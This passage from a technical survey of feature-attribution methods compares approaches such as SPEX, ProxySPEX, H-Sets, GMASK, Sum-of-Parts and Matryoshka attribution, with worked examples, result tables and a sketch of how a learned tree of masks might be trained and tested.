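Each term depends only on whether the number of visible features in T is even or odd. For a pair, 4F(T) is the interaction averaged over all contexts. In the third function, F is 0.25 for {1, 2} and {2, 3}, and 0 for {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}.

SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large. It chooses masks in batches, so that each batch yields sums of coefficients in which usually only one is large. It then repeats the batch with certain features switched between visible and hidden. A coefficient changes sign if an odd number of the features in its set are switched, so the pattern of sign changes over many repetitions identifies the set. To tolerate noise, SPEX uses an error-correcting code, the kind engineers use to send messages over unreliable channels.

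The SPEX paper gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, whereas SPEX detects the interaction between them. On long inputs, SPEX reconstructed the outputs of language models up to 20% better than single-feature methods, and it can handle about 1,000 features. But it needs roughly 20,000 model runs for 100 features.

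### ProxySPEX

Butler and colleagues developed ProxySPEX to reduce this number. It replaces the coding scheme with a cheap imitation of the model, in four steps.

1. It draws masks uniformly at random and runs the model on each. The experiments use between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masks, which is 4,096 to 16,384 for a text of 256 words.
2. It fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. Each of these is a small decision tree that predicts the output from a series of tests, such as whether "never" is visible and, if so, whether "fails" is too. Hundreds or thousands of them add up to the final prediction, with each one correcting the errors of those before it.
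3. It computes the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees exactly and keeps the largest. If a test on feature i leads to the value p when the feature is hidden and q when it is visible, the coefficient is (p + q)/2 for the empty set and (p − q)/2 for {i}. Applying this rule from the bottom of each tree to the top gives all the coefficients.
4. It re-estimates the remaining coefficients by regression on the original outputs if that improves the fit.

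The decision trees are unrelated to a hierarchy of groups. A word can appear in hundreds of trees, each time with different words, so the resulting sets can overlap freely.

| Dataset | Features | Model | Inputs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (sentiment) | 256–512 words | DistilBERT | 20 |
| HotpotQA (questions about several articles) | 64–128 sentences | Llama 3 | 50 |
| DROP (questions about a paragraph) | 256–512 words | Llama 3 | 50 |
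| MS-COCO (images with captions) | 60–85 patches and words | CLIP | 50 |

(The main text gives the Llama models 8 billion parameters, while the appendix describes a version with 3 billion.)

Butler and colleagues measure how well an explanation reconstructs the model by using it to predict the outputs on 1,000 new masks for each input. The score is R², the share of the variance in the outputs that the predictions explain. ProxySPEX scored about 20% higher on average than LASSO, a linear model with one coefficient per feature. ProxySPEX kept improving with more masks, while LASSO levelled off, as expected if it lacks the terms it needs. On the reviews and the captioned images, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. It was only about three and five times faster, respectively, because fitting the trees also takes time.

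These are good reasons to include interactions, but none of the experiments includes a method that builds a single tree of groups. The 20% gain is relative to using no groups, and a good tree might capture much of it.

Interactions also don't help with every task. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to choose which attention heads (components inside a language model) to remove, and it preserved accuracy better than LASSO did. Later, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared methods for finding the five heads that matter most for arithmetic problems. A method that scores each head separately searched 1,024 heads with 300 evaluations and did about as well as ProxySPEX, which searched 96 heads with 500 evaluations. The original ProxySPEX experiments used 5,000 evaluations, though, ten times as many as in this comparison.

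Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, identify a more basic weakness, which is that ProxySPEX reports the interactions of its fitted trees, and these may differ from the model's. Their method, ProxySHAP, also starts from boosted trees, but can add an estimate of the interactions in the error v − v̂, where v̂ is the trees' prediction. ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. The correction mainly helps with fewer than 30 features, and with more features it can add more noise than it removes.

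### "Often hierarchical" does not mean nested

Butler and colleagues found that interactions in language models are "often hierarchical", meaning that the subsets of a strong interaction are often strong too. Interactions can meet this condition without fitting a single tree, as the third function shows. Its six non-zero coefficients belong to the empty set, the three single features, {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Removing any one feature from any of these sets gives another set on the list, so the function scores 1 on their measure, even though {1, 2} and {2, 3} overlap.

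A list that fits a tree scores lower. If {1, 2, 3} replaces {2, 3}, all the sets fit into the tree that joins 1 and 2 first. But only one of the three pairs inside {1, 2, 3} is on this list, so that set scores a third and the average falls to 0.89. A list that includes a set of three features can get a perfect score only if it also includes all three of that set's pairs, and those pairs always overlap. The reported average above 80% is therefore compatible with both nested sets and heavily overlapping ones.

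The finding does support using boosted trees, which learn an interaction more easily if its subsets also have an effect. The trees did poorly on an artificial function made of ten random sets of five features, with no effects from smaller sets. ProxySPEX could therefore miss interactions whose subsets have no effect, so its results alone can't establish that such interactions are rare. But the evidence for the 80% figure came from SPEX, which doesn't have this particular bias.

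### Growing sets of pixels: H-Sets

Images have too many pixels for random masks to identify small sets. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses second derivatives instead, which requires access to the network's internals. The derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\partial x_j$ measures how much the effect of a small change in pixel i depends on pixel j. It is zero if the two contribute separately. For the third function, it is 1 for features 1 and 2, 1 for features 2 and 3, and 0 for features 1 and 3.

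H-Sets starts from an important pixel in one of the regions outlined by SAM. It finds this pixel with Integrated Gradients, a method that scores single pixels by adding up gradients between a baseline and the image. It then adds every pixel for which the second derivative of the model's output with respect to that pixel and the starting pixel exceeds a threshold. It repeats the search from the added pixels until the set reaches 2,000 or 3,000 pixels, depending on the dataset. H-Sets does this for five starting pixels, scores each set and combines the scores into a map.

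This procedure avoids splitting pairs that interact, but it can join features that don't interact. In the third function, it would start at feature 2, which has the highest Integrated Gradients score, and add both 1 and 3 to the same set, although 1 and 3 don't interact and the function has no three-way term. The threshold also excludes negative interactions, so H-Sets, like HEDGE, can miss features that duplicate each other's evidence.

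Mehrotra and colleagues tested H-Sets on 1,000 correctly classified images per setting, drawn from ImageNet and a bird dataset. Their main test, ROAD, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with values estimated from their surroundings and measures how much the network's accuracy falls, with higher ROAD scores being better. MoXI is an earlier method based on interactions between image patches.

| Network | H-Sets, ImageNet / birds | Integrated Gradients | MoXI | H-Sets with random starting pixels |
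|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.34 / 0.65 | 0.13 / 0.61 | 0.32 / 0.58 | 0.30 / 0.50 |
| ResNet101 | 0.26 / 0.63 | 0.23 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.58 | 0.17 / 0.49 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.38 / 0.65 | 0.30 / 0.60 | 0.35 / 0.55 | 0.30 / 0.52 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.37 / 0.60 | 0.06 / 0.56 | 0.33 / 0.59 | 0.32 / 0.57 |

H-Sets came first in all eight settings, by 0.01 to 0.05 over the next-best method. But it did worse than MoXI in all eight when its starting pixels were random, so much of its lead depends on choosing those pixels with a method that ignores interactions. Raising the threshold on the second derivative from 0.1 to 0.8 also made little difference, which is surprising if strong interactions make the sets useful. H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet image, while Integrated Gradients took a fraction of a second, and Mehrotra and colleagues have not yet adapted H-Sets to vision transformers.

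### Graphs in place of trees

A graph can display overlapping pairs that a tree can't. Each feature is a point, and a line joins two features that interact. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, compute the strength of each line by applying Integrated Gradients twice. They tested this on a known function of eight features, with terms including $x_5x_6$ and $x_6x_7x_8$. These terms overlap in feature 6, so a tree would have to separate that feature from some of its partners. After training a model on 500 noisy samples, they recovered the correct interactions, including the three-way ones.

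A graph can also combine attributions from many inputs. *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI* (Moradi, 2025) looks for groups of features across a whole dataset. The method computes an attribution for every feature in every example, links features that tend to receive large attributions in the same examples, and then uses community detection algorithms to find densely connected groups in the resulting network. This makes more sense for tables, where a column such as income means the same thing in every row, than for photographs, where the same pixel can show a bird in one image and sky in the next.

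Features can end up in the same group without interacting, because the groups reflect which features receive large attributions together. If a model simply adds income and house value, and wealthy applicants have high values for both, the two will probably be grouped. Moradi therefore tests for interactions separately, by removing two groups individually and then together. Standard community detection also puts each feature in only one group, so replacing the tree with a graph doesn't by itself allow groups to overlap.

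### How much a tree loses

The best argument for keeping the tree is that people can read it. The ProxySPEX paper (Butler et al.) concedes that interactions are harder to parse than scores for single features. A list of overlapping sets has no obvious order except strength, and a reader who wants to know what the model did with one word may have to combine a dozen entries instead of following one branch of a tree.

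However, the list can be shorter than the tree. A tree over a 256-word review contains 511 groups, while ProxySPEX needed about 200 terms. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduce a language model's outputs on masked inputs. But for ten features, 5% is about 51 sets, while a tree has 19 groups. Which format is more compact therefore depends on the length of the input.

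Defenders of trees can also point out that overlap does not always distort the scores. If a model has only pairwise interactions, the Owen value splits each one equally between its two features, whatever the tree. In the third function, all three trees give the scores 0.5, 1 and 0.5, the same as the Shapley values. Any of the trees is therefore enough here for a reader who wants only a score for each feature. Readers who want to know which features work together do lose information, but even they may find the tree adequate if it comes with a short list of the strongest interactions it separates.

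Researchers could measure whether a tree is good enough by fitting three approximations to the same masked outputs and comparing their R² on new masks. The first would have terms for single features only, the second for the groups of the best available tree, and the third for the same number of freely chosen sets. The gap in R² between the last two is the accuracy lost by requiring a tree. The terms can be parities, which are the Fourier terms above, or products, which are 1 when every feature in the set is visible and 0 otherwise. Every fit also includes a constant. For the third function, the results over all eight masks are as follows.

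| Terms allowed | R² with parity terms | R² with product terms |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Tree that joins 1 and 2 first, or 2 and 3 | 0.875 | 0.917 |
| Tree that joins 1 and 3 first | 0.75 | 0.917 |
| Five freely chosen sets | 1 | 1 |

The two tied trees recover at least half of what single features miss, but neither recovers everything. The scores also depend on the choice of terms. With products, the term for all three features partly makes up for a missing pair, so even the tree that joins the wrong pair scores well. Parity terms reveal that tree's mistake but are too strict elsewhere, since they give the correct tree for the second function only 0.94, while products give it 1. A fair comparison would report results for both kinds of term. The ProxySPEX experiments provide figures for single features and for freely chosen sets, but not for a tree.

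## The case for learning the groups by training

ACD, interaction trees and HEDGE all use the model's responses, but they follow a hand-written rule to choose which groups to merge or split, one step at a time. Some researchers instead treat the groups as parameters and define an objective for good groups. They start from an arbitrary grouping and improve it by gradient descent. A word can then move from one group to another whenever the move improves the objective, whereas a merging rule can't undo an early mistake.

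Someone still has to choose the training objective. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes a simple option, training an explainer directly on differentiable versions of the insertion and deletion scores. This produces a map that ranks pixels but does not group them. Learning groups in the same way requires an objective that measures how good a group is and that gradient descent can optimise.

### GMASK: word groups across two sentences

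*Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2021) presents GMASK, a method for explaining models that compare two sentences. In one example, a model correctly finds a contradiction between a sentence about a man playing an electric guitar on stage and one about a man playing banjo on the floor. The decisive words, "guitar" and "banjo", are in different sentences, so methods that follow the contiguity rule can't isolate the pair.

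In GMASK, each word i has a probability $\phi_i(k)$ of belonging to group k, and each group has an importance $\psi(k)$. The importances add up to 1. At every training step, the method randomly assigns each word to a group according to these probabilities, picks one group according to the importances, and hides all the words outside it. It then adjusts both sets of numbers to reduce

$$\text{CE}(y,\tilde y)-\gamma_1\bigl[H(\bar\phi^{(1)})+H(\bar\phi^{(2)})\bigr]+\gamma_2\,H(\psi).$$

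The first term is the cross-entropy between the original prediction y and the prediction $\tilde y$ on the masked input. It is small when the visible group is enough to produce the same prediction. H is entropy, which is largest when probability is spread evenly and zero when one outcome has all of it. The vectors $\bar\phi^{(1)}$ and $\bar\phi^{(2)}$ are the average group probabilities of the words in each sentence, so the middle term spreads both sentences evenly over the groups, which makes a group likely to contain words from both. The last term concentrates importance on one or a few groups. Chen and colleagues set γ₁ to 10 and γ₂ to 1.

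After training, the score of a word is its chance of being visible:

$$\theta_i=\sum_k \phi_i(k)\,\psi(k).$$

For example, if two groups have importance 0.9 and 0.1, a word that belongs to the first group with probability 0.8 scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The experiments use one dataset on whether a sentence follows from or contradicts another (e-SNLI) and three on whether two texts mean the same thing. The models are BERT and DAttn, a smaller network that aligns the words of the two sentences. The table gives the average fall in the predicted probability as the ten highest-scoring words are removed one by one. IMASK learns a separate mask for each word, and IBA adds noise to words to find which ones the model needs.

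| Method | e-SNLI, DAttn / BERT | Quora | QQP | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA | 0.354 / 0.282 | 0.137 / 0.199 | 0.104 / 0.144 | 0.109 / 0.114 |
| IMASK | 0.324 / 0.292 | 0.140 / 0.232 | 0.087 / 0.139 | 0.064 / 0.130 |
| GMASK | 0.361 / 0.319 | 0.142 / 0.309 | 0.095 / 0.181 | 0.091 / 0.200 |

GMASK led in six of the eight settings and lost to IBA on QQP and MRPC with DAttn. It led in all eight on a second measure, the gap between the results of deleting the least important words first and the most important words first. The comparison with IMASK is the most informative because GMASK scores only the ten words that IMASK has already selected. The two methods should therefore delete the same ten words and differ only in the order. Learning groups clearly improved the order for BERT and helped less for DAttn.

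However, these tests evaluate only the word scores, and there are reasons to doubt the groups. As importance concentrates on one group, the masked inputs rarely include any of the others, so the model has almost no influence on how the remaining words are divided. The even-spread term affects that division, but it doesn't depend on the model. The objective also never compares a group with its parts, so GMASK could put "guitar" and "banjo" in the same group even if each contributed to the prediction separately.

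The groups are flat, meaning that none contains another, and their number is fixed before training. Ten words are selected across the two sentences, and the number of groups equals the number of words selected from the sentence with fewer of them, so there are at most five groups.

### Why sums over single features fall short

Sum-of-Parts also learns flat groups, but it begins with a mathematical argument for using groups at all. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, consider models whose output is a sum of contributions from separate parts of the input. If group G contributes $\alpha_G$, the error on a set S of visible features is

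$$\Bigl|\,v(S)-\sum_{G\subseteq S}\alpha_G\Bigr|,$$

where the sum includes only groups that lie entirely inside S. They prove that if each group is a single feature, some simple functions have a total error, added up over all S, that no choice of contributions can bring below a certain floor.

Their three-feature example is $x_1x_2+x_2x_3$, the function from the previous section whose two important pairs share a feature. The smallest possible totals over the eight subsets of its features are as follows.

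| Groups allowed | Smallest total error |
|---|---|
| Single features | 2 |
| Any one of the three trees | 1 |
| {1, 2} and {2, 3} | 0 |

With single features, the best choice is to credit feature 2 with 1 and the others with nothing. This is off by 1 both when only feature 2 is visible and when all the features are. Crediting the pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3} with 1 each is always right. More generally, for any polynomial in the features, one group for each distinct set of features that appears in a term is enough. Nothing in the proof favors nested groups, and in this example the groups have to overlap.

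Weiqiu You and colleagues conjecture that the floor grows exponentially with the number of features, based on calculations for up to 20 features. The number of subsets also grows exponentially, so the average error per subset can still be small. In one of their examples, the function is zero on almost all subsets when there are many features. With 18 features, giving every feature zero credit produces a total error of 128 over 262,144 subsets, an average of less than 0.0005. Their other example, which removes features from a product of all of them, is a stronger case because their fitted curve implies an average error of about 0.18 with 20 features, for an output that is always 0 or 1.

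### How Sum-of-Parts learns its groups

Sum-of-Parts turns an existing network into a model of this additive kind. An attention module, a component that learns which parts of an input to relate to each other, proposes up to 20 groups for each input, each containing 20% of the image patches or words. The original network, whose weights stay frozen, makes a prediction from each group with everything else hidden. Another attention module then gives each group a weight $c_i$, many of which are zero, and the final output is

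$$f(x)=\sum_i c_i\,h(g_i\odot x),$$

where h is the original network and $g_i$ is the mask of group i. Training adjusts the two attention modules so that f predicts the correct labels. Nobody has to mark objects or phrases, because a useful group is simply one that improves the prediction.

Weiqiu You and colleagues tested this on photographs (ImageNet-S), simulated maps of matter in the universe (CosmoGrid) and questions about a text (MultiRC). They compared it with other models that have built-in explanations, such as BagNet and FRESH, and with standard attribution methods. They converted the attribution methods into models of this kind by giving the network only the 20% of features with the highest scores.

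| Model | ImageNet-S, error | ImageNet-S, IoU | CosmoGrid, squared error | MultiRC, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 9.7% | – | 0.009 | 31.8% |
| Sum-of-Parts | 26.7% | 0.630 | 0.025 | 36.6% |
| SHAP, converted | 30.6% | 0.391 | 0.028 | 45.5% |
| RISE, converted | 73.2% | 0.131 | 0.036 | 36.6% |
| BagNet | 50.1% | 0.314 | – | – |
| FRESH | 53.7% | 0.464 | – | 38.6% |

Among the self-explaining models, Sum-of-Parts had the lowest error on both image tasks and tied with the converted RISE on text. Its groups matched object outlines better than any other method's, although its training used no outlines.

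The comparison with the converted methods doesn't isolate the benefit of learning, because each of those methods uses only one group. In a separate experiment, Sum-of-Parts performed about as well with 5 groups as with 20, but with only 2, its error on ImageNet-S rose by 6 percentage points. That would put its error at roughly 33%, slightly worse than converted SHAP with one group. Much of the advantage may therefore come from having several groups.

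### Explaining a model or replacing it

GMASK explains an existing model, while Sum-of-Parts builds a new one. The additive formula for f describes exactly how the new model combines its groups. But the new model's error rate on ImageNet-S differs from the original network's by 17 percentage points, so the two must disagree on at least 17% of the images. The new model's explanations can't be accurate accounts of the original network's predictions on those images, and they may be inaccurate on the others too.

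The formula also doesn't make it any clearer what the frozen network does inside a group. The module that proposes the groups takes the whole image as input, so it could in principle recognise a beagle first and then encode the answer in the shape of the masks. You and colleagues checked for this by training a separate network to predict the label from the masks alone. It got 0.10% right, which is chance level, compared with 13.40% for masks from one of the converted gradient methods. This suggests that the masks don't encode the label, at least not in a way that this kind of network could detect.

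A self-explaining model makes most sense if people are willing to use it in place of the original, or if they are interested in the subject rather than the network. The cosmology experiment is an example of the second case, because cosmologists want to know which structures in maps of matter reveal two properties of the universe, the density of matter (Ω_m) and how strongly it clumps (σ₈). The groups from Sum-of-Parts often coincided with voids (large regions of low density) or clusters (small regions of very high density). On average, voids accounted for 50.7% of the prediction of Ω_m and 41.5% of the prediction of σ₈, compared with 34.0% and 28.5% for clusters.

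The finding that voids matter more agrees with an earlier study of such networks. But it comes from a model whose squared error is almost three times that of the original network, so cosmologists would need to check whether more accurate models also rely on voids. The method gave a plausible but modest result as a debugging tool on photographs. Objects made up 64.9% of the groups for correct predictions and 57.3% for incorrect ones.

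### Masks that guide other masks

In hierarchical dynamic masks, the method from Peng and colleagues, masks do depend on each other. Within each round of the search, the method first optimises small masks, which have between 6 by 6 and 11 by 11 cells on bird photographs. Each cell covers a large area, so the optimisation can't exploit tiny flaws in the network. The method then enlarges the finished mask, multiplies it cell by cell with a finer one and optimises only the finer one. If a coarse cell has the value 0.8 and two of the finer cells inside it have the values 1 and 0.5, the image is visible in those two cells at strengths of 0.8 and 0.4. Where the coarse mask is zero, the finer mask has no effect.

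This resembles a hierarchy, but the masks never branch into separate groups. The method adds up the masks of all sizes and sets the weakest areas of the sum to zero, which leaves one ordinary map for the round.

Each round hides the regions that earlier rounds found, so the method can find both of the crosses that Hierarchical Perturbation could miss. But if the network needs both eyes to recognise a face, the first round has to find them together, and hiding them leaves nothing for later rounds to find.

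Using three rounds instead of one raised the share of the map that fell on the bird from 53.81% to 57.97%, but barely changed the insertion score (0.8171 to 0.8189). Peng and colleagues used only one round on a dataset of eye scans, so their good results there aren't evidence for or against repeated searches.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, go further and learn sets that really are nested. Their method explains which internal components of a language model, such as attention heads or single neurons, produce an answer. Each component has one learned score $s_i$. At every training step, the method draws a random budget k and gives component i the mask value

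$$\sigma(s_i+c_k),$$

where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant $c_k$ makes the mask values add up to k. Components with low values partly take on the activations they would have on a different input. Training adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer as well as possible at every budget.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, their mask values are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, they are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every value rises with the budget, so a component never leaves the set when the set grows.

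Such sets form a single chain, with each set containing the one before it. A chain is equivalent to a ranking, and it can't represent two groups that form separately and combine later. For the negative reading of "not very good", a chain could contain {not}, {not, good} and the whole phrase. But if a model pairs patch a with c and patch b with d, the chain can include only one of the pairs.

The approach shows that training over many mask sizes at once can work. Arora and colleagues report that earlier methods for learning masks are unstable and need a lot of tuning, partly because they penalise mask size and have to approximate the gradients of all-or-nothing masks. Their method does neither, and it scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for finding the relevant components, against 1.95 for the runner-up. However, the benchmark has no upper limit, and a score far above 1 means that the selected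 components favour the answer more strongly than the full model does, which is different from reproducing the model. Arora and colleagues recognise this and add a measure based on whether the model still prefers the original answer.

### Learning weights on a given tree

Learning weights on a tree is much easier than learning the tree itself. Armstrong (2026), in *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State*, studies systems that pass each task down a tree of options until it reaches one language model or tool. At every branching point, the system stores weights that add up to 1 and adjusts them as it learns which options succeed. The attribution of a group is the product of the weights on the path to it.

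If group A has weight 0.6 and its two members have local weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the members' scores are 0.42 and 0.18, which add up to 0.6. Scores at a finer level therefore always add up to the scores at a coarser one, without any further computation. The scores describe the system's learned preferences and don't show what would happen if a component were missing.

Training the weights doesn't make up for a poorly chosen tree. In Armstrong's main experiment, a system learned to choose among 18 language models for 880 programming problems. He had grouped the models by how well they did on those problems, and he says the experiment isn't meant to show that the method can discover a hierarchy. The agreement between the learned scores and the models' success rates, where 1 means the same order, was 0.739, and it fell to 0.507 when he shuffled the models across the groups. On another programming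 benchmark, HumanEval, regrouping the models to suit the benchmark raised the agreement from 0.105 to 0.476.

The same distinction applies to explanations of input features. *Explaining Black-box Model Predictions via Two-level Nested Feature Attributions with Consistency Property* (2024) trains simple models to imitate the original model on altered inputs and uses them to score both groups of features and the individual features within them, but someone has to supply the groups.

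### Learning the nested groups themselves

The closest existing method comes from research on graphs, such as molecules, where the features are atoms and the links are chemical bonds. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From GNNs to Trees*, train a classifier that repeatedly groups the nodes of a graph. At each level, a small network calculates the probability that each node belongs to each of a fixed number of clusters, and these clusters become the nodes of a smaller graph at the next level. In a protein, the method could in principle merge atoms into amino acids and amino acids into larger regions.

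One training objective covers all the levels. It combines the classification error with a term that preserves the links of the original graph and others that keep alternative groupings varied. An error in the final prediction can therefore change a grouping at the bottom, which no step-by-step merging rule allows. The groups are soft, so a node can belong partly to several clusters. (The "trees" in the title are something else. Their nodes are whole simplified graphs, and their branches are slightly different ways of simplifying the same graph.)

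This is a self-explaining classifier for graphs, so it doesn't explain an existing image or text model. For text, *A Multi-Grained Self-Interpretable Symbolic-Neural Model For Single/Multi-Labeled Text Classification* (2023) also trains a new classifier, which predicts a label for every phrase in a syntactic tree without training on phrase labels. Soft decision trees, as in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017), are also learned hierarchies, but of decisions rather than features.

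| Method | What it groups or ranks | Arrangement | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMASK | words | flat | an existing model |
| Sum-of-Parts | image patches or words | flat, overlap allowed | a new model |
| Hierarchical dynamic masks | pixels | sequential | an existing model |
| Matryoshka attribution | internal components | nested, one learned chain | an existing model |
| Routing-state attribution | language models, tools | nested, tree given | an existing system |
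| Yang and colleagues | nodes of a graph | nested, learned | a new model |

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026 found no method that learns a tree of input masks end to end for an existing image or text model. The searches didn't cover unsupervised parsing, where models learn sentence structure without labelled trees, or image models that learn to segment at several levels. Either area may have techniques that would transfer.

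### What a learned tree of masks could look like

The following construction is an illustration and not a published method. It starts with a mask m that keeps every feature. A gate g, with one number between 0 and 1 for each feature, splits this mask into two:

$$m_{1}=m\odot g,\qquad m_{2}=m\odot(1-g).$$

The two smaller masks always add up to m. Each has its own gate, which splits it in the same way. If all the gates end up at 0 or 1, every feature is in exactly one group at each level and the result is a proper tree. A feature's mask value in a group is the product of the gate values on the path to that group. Armstrong's routing weights work the same way, except that here every feature has its own weights.

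Now let f(m) be the model's output on the input masked with m, shifted so that the fully hidden input gives 0. Gradient descent could adjust all the gates together to minimise

$$\sum_{\text{cuts}} 2^{-d}\,\bigl[f(m)-f(m\odot g)-f(m\odot(1-g))\bigr]^2,$$

where d is the depth of the cut, starting from 0 at the top. With gates of 0 or 1, the expression in brackets is the interaction between the two groups.

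The interactions are squared because their plain sum is the same for every tree, as it was for "not very good". The factor $2^{-d}$ is needed because every tree has the interactions at some node, and the factor makes those lower in the tree count less. For the function $x_1x_2+x_3$, a tree that joins 1 and 2 first has an interaction of 1 at the bottom and 0 at the top, while a tree that joins 1 and 3 first has the reverse. Both trees would have a loss of 1 without the factor, but with it the correct tree has a loss of 0.5 and the other still has a loss of 1.

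For that phrase, the interactions calculated earlier give the following costs.

| Pair at the bottom | Top interaction | Bottom interaction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| very good | −4.5 | 1 | 20.75 |
| not very | −3.5 | 0 | 12.25 |
| not good | −0.5 | −3 | 4.75 |

Keeping "not" with "good" clearly scores better under the objective. A simple cutting rule would also keep them together here, so training would only show an advantage on larger inputs. HEDGE's first cut doesn't depend on the later ones, but with training, a large interaction lower in the hierarchy can also change the gate at the top.

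### Why training could fail

The most obvious problem is that training can minimize the interaction by not cutting at all. If every value in a gate is 1, one of the two masks is empty, the other equals m, and the interaction is exactly zero. Cutting off a single irrelevant feature also gives zero interaction. Suppose the model that pairs patch a with c and b with d also receives a patch of sky, e, which it ignores. Separating {a, c} from {b, d, e} gives zero interaction, as we want, but so does separating e from everything else. In a photograph with 50,000 pixels, most of them irrelevant, a tree could have thousands of levels that each remove only one pixel.

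An extra term that favours equal halves, like the even-spread term in GMASK, would exclude both kinds of trivial cut. In the example with five patches, it leaves only {a, c} against {b, d, e} and {a, c, e} against {b, d}, and both keep the interacting pairs together. But the model's own groups may be very unequal. If an object covers 5% of an image, roughly isolating it takes at least four even cuts, and the groups above it will all contain background. The interaction trees described earlier instead divide each interaction by the other effects of the two groups. A similar ratio might work here, although it becomes unstable when those effects are close to zero.

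Gradient descent also stalls if every feature's gate starts at 0.5, the natural choice because it favours neither group. Replacing g with 1 − g only swaps the two groups and leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss is symmetric around that point and its gradient with respect to g is exactly zero there, whatever the model. The gates therefore need a random perturbation to start moving. GMASK also starts with equal probabilities, and it presumably avoids stalling because it assigns the words at random.

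When the groups are learned by training, the result depends on the random start. Even for a model with only pairwise interactions, splitting its inputs into two equal halves with the least interaction between them is a well-known hard problem, and gradient descent may settle on a split that no small change improves. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021), which trains decision trees on a network's internal features and derives masks from them, acknowledges that training could lead to very different trees, and even different masks, because of local optima or redundant features. Ties between equally good trees also make the result vary, and better optimisation would not remove them. Running the training several times would at least show how much the tree varies.

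Half-masked inputs may be the most serious difficulty. During training, the gates take values between 0 and 1, so the model receives faded pixels or blends of a word and its replacement. Its outputs on these inputs may not show how it behaves when features are fully visible or fully hidden. For example, a model that multiplies the mask values of features 1 and 2 and a model that takes the smaller value both output 1 when the two features are fully visible and 0 when either is fully hidden. When both mask values are 0.5, however, the first outputs 0.25 and the second outputs 0.5.

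| Gate values for features 1 and 2 | Interaction, product | Interaction, smaller value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (kept together) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 (separated) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (undecided) | 0.5 | 0 |

With the product, the objective favours moving away from the undecided gates once something breaks the symmetry. With the smaller value, undecided gates are already optimal, and training may never produce groups. A real image classifier could instead recognise a bird equally well in a faded photograph. Both half-masked copies would then give the full output, and the interaction would be strongly negative even though the gates had separated nothing.

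Sum-of-Parts, by You and colleagues, avoids half-masked inputs for a related reason. A feature with a mask value close to zero still passes information to the network, so the method uses only 0 and 1. Sampling all-or-nothing masks, as GMASK does, comes closer to this, but it makes the gradients noisy, so GMASK needs 100 to 1,000 sampled masks for each explanation. Another option is to push the gates gradually towards 0 or 1 during training, but this risks fixing them before they reach a good grouping.

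Finally, searching for masks separately for each input takes a lot of computation. A tree with four levels of cuts has 30 masks below the root, and each mask needs a model run and a gradient calculation at every step. With 800 steps, the number Peng and colleagues use for their masks, one explanation would take 24,000 runs, compared with SHAP's default of 500. A network that proposes the gates for any input, as the attention module in Sum-of-Parts does for its groups, could spread this computation over many explanations. But it would have to learn groupings that generalize across inputs, and its proposals for a particular input could be worse than those from a separate search.

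## How to test whether a hierarchy is the right one

A learned tree needs an independent check even if its training loss is very low, because the loss only measures what its designer chose to reward. The right check depends on the tree's purpose, which may be to find the important pixels or words quickly, to show which features the model combines, or to help people make better decisions about the model. The dispute over where trees should come from is mostly about how models combine features, and the standard tests provide little evidence about that.

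### Different trees with the same score

Insertion and deletion tests use only the order in which the features are ranked. The three possible trees for "not very good" give different Owen values, and the value of "very" even changes sign, but all three rank the words in the same order, from highest to lowest: "good", "very", "not". Inserting the words in that order takes the output from 0 to 2, then 3, then −2. Deleting them in that order takes it from −2 to −0.5, where it stays after the second deletion, and then to 0. All three trees therefore get identical scores on both tests, although they describe the phrase in incompatible ways.

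Ju and colleagues apply the deletion test to groups of words. They remove the highest-scoring groups, skipping any larger group that contains one already chosen, and remove the same number of words for every method. The result then depends on the tree, so comparing their trees with randomly merged ones is informative. But the test still examines only a few top groups, and its result also depends on how the words are removed. On SST-2, with 10% of the words removed, a local version of the Shapley value does worse than hiding one word at a time when padding replaces the words (31.9 against 34.8 points), but better when the words are deleted (38.8 against 34.6).

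IoU depends on the shape of the groups, but it compares them with an object's outline, which the model may not use. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it doesn't bias the comparison, because all methods are tested under the same conditions. However, those conditions favour colour trees, whose groups tend to end at the object's border. Rashid and colleagues themselves attribute their method's high IoU with ResNet50 to its ability to follow borders. A fairer comparison would also report each tree's IoU when its regions are scored at random.

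### Experiment E2 measures speed

Experiment E2 avoids this mismatch because Rashid and colleagues replaced the network with an artificial model whose output depends only on how much of the object is visible. A high IoU therefore does indicate a faithful map. Replacing the network also removes the risk that it would respond strangely to grey pixels.

The model in the experiment is linear, so it has no interactions and therefore no groupings for a tree to match, though Rashid and colleagues call the experiment fully unbiased because of this linearity.

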